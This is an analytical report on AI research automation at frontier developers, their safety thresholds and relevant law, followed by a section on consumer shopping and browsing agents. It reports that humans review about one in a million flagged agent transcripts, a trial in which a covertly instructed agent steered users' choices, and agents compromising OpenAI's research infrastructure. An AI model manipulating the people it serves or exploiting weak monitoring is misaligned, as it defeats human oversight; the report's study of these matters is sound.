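The median OpenAI researcher's use more than tripled between July and late August, while the heaviest spenders in Ramp's records briefly cut back. OpenAI's researchers evidently didn't have to cut back too. This is only weak evidence that cautious customers don't restrain developers, because those customers were saving money rather than limiting what agents could do. A long fall in revenue might also have a different effect.

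### What the counts leave out

None of these figures measures research progress. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the extra code did work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for instance, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors in Anthropic's API. The engineer in charge thought the same work would have taken a person four years, so without Claude nobody would have tried it. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of research. OpenAI likewise expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its counts of agents and experiments.

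A single project can also distort a ratio of agent time to human time. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or 110,000 eight-hour workdays, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. In a research organisation of 1,000 people, who work about 65,000 days in a quarter, this project would raise the quarter's average ratio by 1.7.

Agents' success also varies a lot by task, and a count of agent hours includes time spent on failed tasks. Udinmwen reports OpenAI's finding that agents could complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs a finished model.

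Staff at an AI developer have unusual reasons to use agents. OpenAI's employees can use them without limit, know the models well, and share what works with each other, so Johnston and colleagues warn that the company's use is "not representative of the typical organization today". A bank that pays for every token will skip jobs that an OpenAI employee hands to an agent out of curiosity. Part of the gap therefore reflects price and encouragement rather than differences in caution.

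Companies also compile nearly all these figures about themselves, and they have reasons both to overstate and to understate them. All six people who wrote the Codex study were OpenAI employees or paid contractors, and OpenAI sells Codex, so evidence that agents are transforming work is good advertising. Anthropic has the same interest with Claude, but it has also promised to treat very fast AI-driven progress as a warning sign. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two seemed plausible. Readers of the public version couldn't tell how close to two the company thought it was.

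### Whether the research itself is faster

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspected the true gain was somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the claim could mean several things. In the strongest sense, AI is as useful to Anthropic as having its employees do everything, including thinking and sitting in meetings, four times as fast without AI. In a weaker sense, last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which can be true even if people chose much of that work because AI had made it easy. The share of work that AI does is a separate measure. Agents that write 90% of the code don't make research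 ten times as fast, because people still do the rest of the work at their own speed.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed with low confidence that the speed-up in the demanding sense was about 1.55. It also offered a rough way to convert such a speed-up into faster AI progress. Suppose that employees work s times as fast while the computing power for their experiments stays the same. Research then speeds up by s^0.55, because people still have to wait for experiments. Research supplies about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs supply the rest, so

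overall pace = (2/3) × s^0.55 + 1/3.

In the disagreement over one survey answer, a speed-up of 4 would mean AI was making AI progress about 75% faster, while Redwood's own guess of 1.55 would mean only about 18% faster.

Surveys are a poor way to settle this. In a METR experiment published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

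To get better evidence, METR's staff then spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and headcount, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

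The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which made its later growth look faster. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

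*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of the benefit came from AI helping researchers. According to a summary of the findings by the educational organisation Globaia, agents couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own.

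Redwood's formula lets us compare the two estimates. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace 1.8 times. That would require employees to work about 4.2 times as fast, roughly the speed-up that Redwood found very unlikely in the spring. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic had better models by October. The same calculation gives a speed-up of only about 1.75 at METR's lower figure of 1.3, which is close to Redwood's guess, and more than 9 at a figure of 3. The evidence supports a real acceleration, but it doesn't yet show whether the acceleration is moderate or enormous.

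Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR's conclusion is still much better evidence than a company's own survey, because METR took no payment for the work and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence.

The finding also bears on a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the company's prospectus says it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Anthropic meets it once progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

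### Gaps in time, intensity and permissions

A developer can be ahead of its customers by using a model earlier, using it more, or letting it do more. The evidence for these three differs a great deal.

Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview by March 2026. Anthropic then offered it only to a restricted group, and most customers had to wait until June for a comparable model, Fable 5. That lag was roughly three months, or about nine for a bank that tests each new model for half a year. One case can't show whether such lags are getting longer. But if progress has doubled in speed, three months now bring as much improvement as six used to, so the capability gap between staff and customers could be growing even if the delay stays the same.

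The gap in intensity is the best documented. The gap in running time was widening in the spring of 2026. Very heavy users at OpenAI increased their agents' total daily running time by 88%, while those at customer organisations increased theirs by about 25%, so the ratio between them grew by half in about two months. The gap in Codex's share of tokens has to narrow, because that share is already about 99.8% among OpenAI's workers and is still rising at customer organisations. For the average engineer at a customer organisation, it was five times as large in June as at the start of the year. Later figures on agent workdays show OpenAI's internal use still growing fast, but OpenAI has published no matching series for customers.

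Cautious banks mainly restrict what agents are permitted to do, so permissions matter most for judging a bank's influence, but the evidence on them is the thinnest. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and Claude worked through the live jobs, found the faulty setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Few banks would let an agent experiment on live systems like this. But one incident doesn't show what agents at Anthropic are normally allowed to do, and although OpenAI doesn't limit how much its staff use agents, it may still limit what those agents can access.

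Chan and colleagues propose that companies keep lists of the permissions they give AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues want developers to disclose how much computing power agents can allocate at their own discretion and which training runs they can access. Until developers publish this information, outsiders can't tell whether this gap is widening. The rise in work that Claude leads suggests agents are making more of the smaller decisions. People still approve the results of that work, and OpenAI says people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems.

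## What decides how freely a developer uses its own agents

A bank's agent that waits for a credit officer delays a loan file, while a frontier developer's agent that waits for a researcher delays the next model and any later models that model would have helped to build. Customers' caution could still influence how much the developer lets its agents do alone, which is the fourth link in the chain, but it competes with the pressure to avoid that delay and with the influence of rivals, computing power, company policy and law.

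### The cost of waiting for people

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job does little good if the rest still runs at its old speed. Pistillo and colleagues apply this argument, which engineers call Amdahl's law, to AI research. Let p be the share of a project's original working time that agents take over, and let s be how many times faster than people they work. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

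S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose agents are ten times as fast as people. If agents do 90% of the work, people still spend 10% of the original time on the rest and the agents spend 9%, so the project is about 5.3 times as fast. If agents do 99%, it is about 9.2 times as fast.

| Share automated | Speed-up if agents are 10 times as fast | Time saved by automating another 1% of the original work | Speed-up if agents are 50 times as fast | Time saved by automating another 1% of the original work |
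|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.6% | 2.0 | 1.9% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 4.7% | 8.5 | 8.3% |
| 99% | 9.2 | 8.3% | 33.6 | 32.9% |

Suppose an approval took up 1% of the original project's time, and agents work 10 times as fast as people. While people still do half the work, handing the approval to an agent saves less than 2% of the project's time. If it is the last human step, handing it over saves 8%, or a third if agents are 50 times as fast as people. The approval takes a person no longer than before, but it makes up a larger share of the project because the other steps have sped up, so better agents increase the pressure to drop it.

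Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people seems to show how much this waiting already slows agents. But sources disagree about what the figure measures. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports instead that waiting for people causes 80% of sessions' delays. In that case, if delays filled half of a session, waiting for people would take up only 40% of it. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reads the company's study as showing that agents wait for people more than they work, which favours the first version.

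Even if sessions are idle 80% of the time, removing the waits would make each session five times as fast, but wouldn't speed up the whole company that much. An employee who keeps five such sessions open already has one agent working on average, and idle agents use hardly any computing power. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

Human attention is still scarce. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents write. Anthropic has responded partly by automating the checks, and says a Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to its code before they are merged. In the company's test on old changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

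People review very little of what a developer's own agents do. Pistillo and colleagues report that monitoring software on Anthropic's most-used internal platform flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. The software flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read no more than about one in a million of all transcripts. At a bank, by contrast, a credit officer may sign every draft an agent produces.

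Human approval may also provide less control than it appears to. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people whose AI agent had secretly been told to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. The figure would be more informative alongside the share who would have chosen that option anyway. But if people mostly approve what agents propose, requiring approval slows the work and adds little safety, which gives a developer another reason to drop the step.

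For now, people stay involved largely because agents still need their help. OpenAI reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote.

That need is shrinking. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, though people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

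Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Its best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This sample favors the models, since the researcher's choice could always be improved. The trend is still relevant because choosing the next step is much of the work people still do.

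### Rivals and the plan to close the loop

"Closing the loop" is Anthropic's phrase for a possible future stage at which agents build and train models themselves, so that Claude could continuously improve Claude. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that it will lose to rivals without this, as Mowshowitz noted. The warning alone is weak evidence of what managers believe, because companies fill prospectuses with warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Anthropic made a similar argument in May 2026, well before the filing, when it wrote that once frontier models help to build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

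Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much a developer loses by using its own agents less freely. Suppose two developers start level, with agents that work ten times as fast as people, but one leaves a tenth of the work to people and the other leaves a hundredth. In the time the first does 12 months' worth of research, the second does about 21. Both also have to wait for experiments to run, and Redwood Research's rough adjustment for that reduces the 21 months to about 16. A four-month lead is still large in an industry that releases new models every few months.

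OpenAI is pursuing much the same goal, aiming to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that works under human supervision. It says it reached an intermediate goal in September 2026, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Rivalry is one reason it gives, but it also wants automated researchers to work on safety and make advanced AI cheaper. OpenAI adds that it doesn't yet know how to get all the way to AI that improves itself safely, and that these benefits don't make rapid self-improvement desirable.

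Some people inside these companies want to go more slowly. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed an open statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down in a September essay. But as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own and will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also expects its figures on AI-led research, oversight and computing power to change if developers coordinate their pace, which suggests that rivalry now affects all three. If Amodei's own argument hasn't led the company to hold its agents back alone, a bank's preference for approval screens is unlikely to.

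### Money and the contest for chips

Customers pay for research, but they compete with researchers for the same chips. OpenAI calls computing power a limiting factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Pistillo and colleagues quote an AI researcher's guess that a developer with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than developers make today.

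Tully puts seven of Anthropic's contracts for computing power at $630 billion in total. About 70% of that, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. Other totals differ, presumably because they count different agreements. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) gives more than $530 billion over eight to ten years, including about $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic paid the $441 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $44 billion a year, or about two-thirds of its annualized third-quarter revenue.

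Under these contracts, a developer owes rent on its chips whether or not customers use them. When customers want all its capacity, every hour of chip time that goes to its researchers costs it revenue. If demand falls, the developer can run more of its own agents on the spare chips at almost no extra cost. Weak demand from cautious buyers could therefore increase internal use of agents for a while. This is an inference, and no published case shows it happening.

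The effect could be moderately large. Suppose customers use 60% of a developer's capacity and its own staff use 40%. Regulated buyers account for 15% of customers' use, and their restrictions cut that share in half, which frees 4.5% of all capacity. If all of it goes to the developer's staff, internal use rises by about 11%. In the longer run the effect reverses, because a developer that earns less will reserve less capacity. If its capacity falls by 7.5% and it keeps the same split, its staff get 37% of the original capacity instead of 40%.

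OpenAI has published the nearest thing to a test. On 7 August 2026, it restricted a new model called Astra to more secure research environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads it analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the chips and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that computing power under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses".

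Researchers can evidently put spare chips to use within a week. But these chips were freed by a safety restriction rather than weak sales, and they never left the research organisation. A developer whose customers buy less has other choices, such as lowering prices, raising usage limits or ending the cancellable contracts.

There are two reasons to think research would take much of the spare capacity anyway. First, a researcher's agent runs in essentially the same way as a customer's, so the developer can easily switch chips between them. Second, research has many small jobs waiting. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, compared OpenAI with the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax and found that final training runs made up a small share of research computing at all three. Most of the rest goes to experiments and other development work, which a company can expand a little at a time.

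Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, but it apparently had no spare chips. Rijo reported that it spent $5 billion on short-term computing power that quarter, which it would have had little reason to do if it had idle capacity. OpenAI fits slightly better with the idea that slower growth frees chips for a developer's own agents. Its annualised revenue was flat in the autumn while its researchers' use of agents grew by more than 80%, though better models could explain that increase just as well.

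Knowing how each developer divides its chips between customers and research would help, but outside checks have been limited. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR's assessment of Anthropic was originally going to include a check of how much computing power the company devotes to safety, but this was dropped partway through.

### Company thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are safety policies that each include a threshold for AI research automation. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

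| Developer | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause | Anthropic is considering compulsory human approval of certain decisions |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI fully automates AI research, or brings a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
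| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can do all the work of any AI research team at Google at a similar cost | Stronger security and a review of the safety case, including for large-scale internal use |

Most of these responses let the agents keep working. For example, a developer that reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold has to guard its model against theft, but it may keep using the model for research as much as it likes. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is much stricter, but a developer reaches it only after handing nearly all of its work to agents.

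Anthropic's threshold is the closest to taking effect, since the company says it may reach it very soon. The threshold could be a real constraint if Anthropic decided to require human approval for, say, every large training run. But Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic hasn't said which decisions it means, and that it is unclear which consequential decisions any developer has committed to leaving to humans.

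The developers also measure their own progress towards the thresholds and can rewrite the policies. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Customers have no vote on this, and outsiders in general will have little formal say even after Anthropic sells shares to the public. According to the prospectus it filed in October, a company owned by its co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the directors, and it could in principle insist on tighter limits.

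OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is the best evidence that a developer will restrict its own agents. After finding on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service in which its models trained and restored it with significant extra restrictions. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. The August restrictions on Astra came directly from the Preparedness Framework's rules on hacking, not those on research automation. OpenAI attributes none of these steps to customers. Judging by the 85% figure, the August restrictions changed which model researchers used and where they used it much more than how much research they did.

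### What the law requires

California has the clearest law on internal use. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send summaries of its assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a model evading its developer's control.

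SB 53 doesn't limit what an agent may do inside the company that developed it. A developer may let agents start training runs without approval, provided it assesses the risk and reports on it. The law does make company policies harder to ignore, because a developer that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue roughly every eight minutes in the third quarter, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why.

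New York's RAISE Act adds little to this for internal use. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law, and its duties are due to start on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with the 15 days California generally allows. California may soon ask for more detail. According to Pistillo and colleagues, its Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that developers be required to report how far they have automated AI research.

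The European Union's AI Act may cover a model that a developer keeps for itself, depending on how the developer uses it. The act applies to models that a company places on the market, and it exempts research and development before that point. Its explanatory text says that a developer's own model counts as on the market once it is part of a system that the developer offers or puts into service. But this doesn't apply if the developer uses the model only for internal processes that are "not essential for providing a product or a service to third parties" and don't affect people's rights.

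It is debatable whether an agent that helps train the next model is essential to a product. No customer uses the agent, which is a reason to exclude it, but the developer might have no competitive product to sell without it. Kwon and Casper count this kind of unclear scope among the gaps through which internal systems could escape regulation. If the developer also sells the model, the act plainly covers the model itself, but it is still debatable how far the duties extend to what the model does in the research cluster.

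Developers that sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, commit to assessing severe risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life, which would include internal use before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, but Meta refused. The main report that signatories owe the EU's AI Office is tied to putting a model on the market, so they may never have to file one for a model they don't sell.

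In the United States, Congress has several relevant bills before it:

- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would require safety frameworks from frontier developers and give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced on the same day, would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security.
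- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a federal testing programme whose tasks include recommending ways to contain dangerous systems.

All three were still proposals when Pistillo and colleagues reviewed them in November 2026. They will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. Emergency powers could matter a great deal because they would let an official order a developer to stop its agents. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed rules largely don't require developers to disclose specifics about the research decisions they hand to agents.

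### Where customers' caution ranks

The order below roughly reflects how much a developer's use of its agents would change if each of these forces disappeared. It is a judgement, and the middle places are the least certain.

1. **Speed and rivalry.** If agents didn't speed up research, developers would have little reason to run tens of thousands of them. Without rivals, they would probably still use agents heavily but could better afford to wait for people.
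2. **The developer's own fear of its agents.** This has visibly taken permissions away, at OpenAI in July and August 2026. It ranks below speed because the restrictions came after something had gone wrong or looked about to, and much of the work resumed or moved elsewhere.
3. **Computing power.** It limits how many agents can run, but has less effect on what each one may do.
4. **Law.** Without SB 53, developers would report less to California, but their agents would probably have much the same permissions. Law could rise to the top of the list if Congress created emergency powers and an official used them.
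5. **Customers' caution.** If every bank dropped its approval rules tomorrow, there is no clear reason why a developer would change the permissions in its research cluster.

Customers' spending affects how freely a developer uses its own agents far more than their caution does, because sales help pay for the computing power. Caution affects the research budget only when it reduces that spending, and in the short run lower sales might even free chips for the developer's own agents.

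## Consumer agents that browse, shop and operate computers

A consumer can give an agent access to an email account and a payment card in a few minutes, without going through vendor review or a compliance department. Any limits on these agents have to come from their developers, their users, or the businesses the agents deal with.

### How a consumer agent works

The agent works in a loop. It reads a web page or a screenshot, the model chooses an action such as clicking a button, software carries it out, and the agent looks at the result. It usually acts through the user's logged-in accounts, so it may look like an ordinary customer to a website. At set points, such as before a payment, it pauses and asks the user to confirm.

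An agent's browser can run on the user's computer or in the developer's cloud. Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, runs on the user's computer. Its assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Meta's agent, Muse, has its own browser on a computer in Meta's cloud, so it can keep working after the user closes the app (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse*). OpenAI offers both kinds in its ChatGPT desktop app, according to *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026).

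### One purchase

Suppose someone asks Muse to buy walking boots for under $150. The user has already chosen which accounts Muse may use and what it may do with them, such as whether it may send email or only read it. Muse opens a shop's website, logs in with a password that the model can't see, compares boots and adds a pair to the basket. A separate agent called Sentinel checks everything Muse sends to the internet. It lets low-risk steps through and asks the user before anything consequential, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. When the user approves the boots, the payment service Link generates a single-use card number, and Muse enters it at the checkout.

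| Step | Who can object | How |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the agent | App store | Reject or remove the app |
| Connecting accounts | User | Withhold an account or allow reading only |
| Opening the shop's website | Merchant | Block the agent |
| Logging in | Merchant | Demand a code from the user's phone |
| Choosing the boots | User | Interrupt, if the user is watching |
| Confirming the order | User | Refuse |
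| Paying | Bank or card company | Decline the payment or ask the cardholder to verify it |
| After delivery | User | Return the boots or dispute the charge |

The agent's developer shapes most of these steps, because its software determines which actions need approval. A bank sees little more than an amount and a shop's name, so it may detect a stolen card but can't tell that the agent has picked the wrong boots.

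### How many people use them

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which could browse and shop for subscribers. About 4 million people used it in its best week, or 11% of the 35 million weekly users who paid for ChatGPT, according to The Information. Within months, weekly use had fallen below 1 million people (The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*), which is less than 3% of subscribers even if their number hadn't grown. Most of the 4 million had presumably tried the agent and found no regular use for it.

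OpenAI also retired Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent, on 9 August 2026, less than a year after launch. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI announced that the browser's agentic features would move into ChatGPT and Codex. The retirement was therefore not a retreat from autonomy, and counting discontinued products would give a misleading picture of where the technology is going.

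By July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 10 million people a week used Codex or its newer companion, ChatGPT Work (The Next Web, 2026). That total includes people using them for their jobs, and most of the use is programming. Only a little over a million people used Codex for work outside software. ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, so even the full 10 million is about 1% of that number.

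Muse started faster, with more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada setting up accounts by 21 October, about six weeks after Meta announced it (Veiga, 2026, in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). But setting up an account amounts at most to trying the product. If Muse kept users at the same rate as ChatGPT Agent, about 2.5 million of those people would still be using it each week a few months later.

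Among the other large companies, Perplexity made Comet free to everyone in October 2025, Anthropic had opened its Chrome extension to all paying subscribers by the end of that year, and Google added an agent to Chrome for American subscribers in January 2026. Weekly usage figures for these three are hard to find. A reasonable guess is that between a few million and a few tens of millions of people use a browsing or shopping agent in a given week. Google could raise that number quickly because billions of people already have Chrome.

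### What takes the place of procurement

Merchants have put up the most visible resistance. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant out of Amazon accounts. The central law in the case was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order. The judges held that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for using agents (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

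The ruling is narrow because the judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions on other grounds and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The court let the decision stand on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court eleven days later that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges.

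The court's reasoning may not protect every agent. The judges relied on the user's own computer contacting Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and send back instructions. Muse's browser runs on Meta's computers, so those computers contact Amazon instead. The judges also wrote that Comet's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). An agent that shopped for weeks without instructions might look less like its user's tool, which gives developers a modest legal reason to keep the user involved.

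Amazon began blocking Meta's shopping agent, Muse, on 20 September without waiting for a court ruling. Meta had declined its request to remove Amazon from the agent. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials and bypasses Amazon's personalised pages. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

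A block like this stops an agent completely at one shop but leaves it just as autonomous everywhere else. Amazon's motives are also at least partly commercial. Its own agent, Buy for Me, buys from other companies' websites, so Amazon evidently doesn't object to unattended shopping in general. A deal with Meta could quickly end the block.

Banks and card companies are the next strongest limit on consumer agents, since every purchase needs a payment. Banks that block outside agents from customers' accounts limit these agents directly, whether or not they buy AI themselves. In this market, a cautious bank probably has more influence by blocking agents than by being a developer's customer.

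Card networks, though, mostly want agents to make purchases. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced systems that give an agent its own card credentials, to use within limits the cardholder sets beforehand. These limits cap the damage an agent can do while allowing it more autonomy. With a limit of $200 a week, for example, the agent can make several purchases without asking about each one.

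Consumer law usually applies after something has gone wrong. American law generally caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card purchases at $50, but an agent's purchase may count as authorised if the cardholder told it to go shopping. Shoppers in the European Union can return most online purchases within 14 days. Link's protections for Muse purchases include free returns and cover for damaged or lost items. These protections make an agent's mistakes cheaper for its user, who then has less reason to check its work.

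Private lawsuits can make a developer keep its promises. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) describes a class action from November over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works. If the users win, Perplexity may have to fix the setting or pay damages, but neither would make the assistant ask for permission more often.

In practice, app stores do little to limit agents' autonomy, even though they can remove an agent from hundreds of millions of phones. The iPhone's operating system stops one app from operating another, which would severely limit an agent that ran on the phone. But Muse runs in the cloud, and people can reach it through a website or by messaging it in WhatsApp.

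Default settings probably influence a consumer agent's everyday behavior the most, because few people change them. Muse, for example, requires the user's approval by default before it sends an email or buys something. But the developer chooses the defaults and can loosen them in an update. A bank that disliked such a change could delay the update or enforce its own approvals, while a consumer can usually only accept the change or stop using the agent.

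### Whether consumers want more autonomy

ChatGPT Agent's use declined for mixed reasons, not only caution. The Decoder reports that people didn't know what to do with it or didn't know it existed, and that slowness, unreliability and security problems added to the decline. Security worries are a reason for caution, but someone who gives up because an agent is slow and unreliable will want a more capable agent, not a more restricted one.

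People who do use agents often give them large jobs. In OpenAI's sample of individual Codex users from May 2026, 70.2% had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% had made one that would take more than eight hours. A model estimated those times, and the sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their data, who may be more trusting than most. The number of individual users who aren't developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and June 2026, though from a very small base.

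OpenAI has responded to this sort of demand. In February 2026 it announced that it had reduced the "laziness" of Atlas's agent, making it more persistent at tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, 2026). The change let the agent work longer but didn't necessarily let it do anything new without approval.

Distrust affects the design of consumer agents much as it affects the design of a bank's agents. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) describes the launch as a bet that people will adopt agents if they find them simple and can trust them. Meta gave Muse approval points, restricted access and a full record of its actions. A compliance officer would recognise these controls, but their commercial purpose is to persuade people to let an agent handle their email and shopping. Initial caution can also wear off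 quickly, though the example here is only one person's experience. In Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time*, a reporter who had covered cybersecurity for years and was wary of agents let them sort email and make appointments after about a month of use.

Pricing gives developers less reason to increase autonomy in consumer agents than in coding agents. When a consumer pays a flat subscription or nothing, a long run costs the developer money but brings in no extra revenue. Meta offers most of Muse free, but Mark Zuckerberg expects it to earn more per user than the company's apps (Bell, 2026, in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). If that money comes from purchases or paid plans, Meta will want Muse to do more for each user. Developers that depend mainly on businesses for revenue have less financial reason to give consumers what they want.

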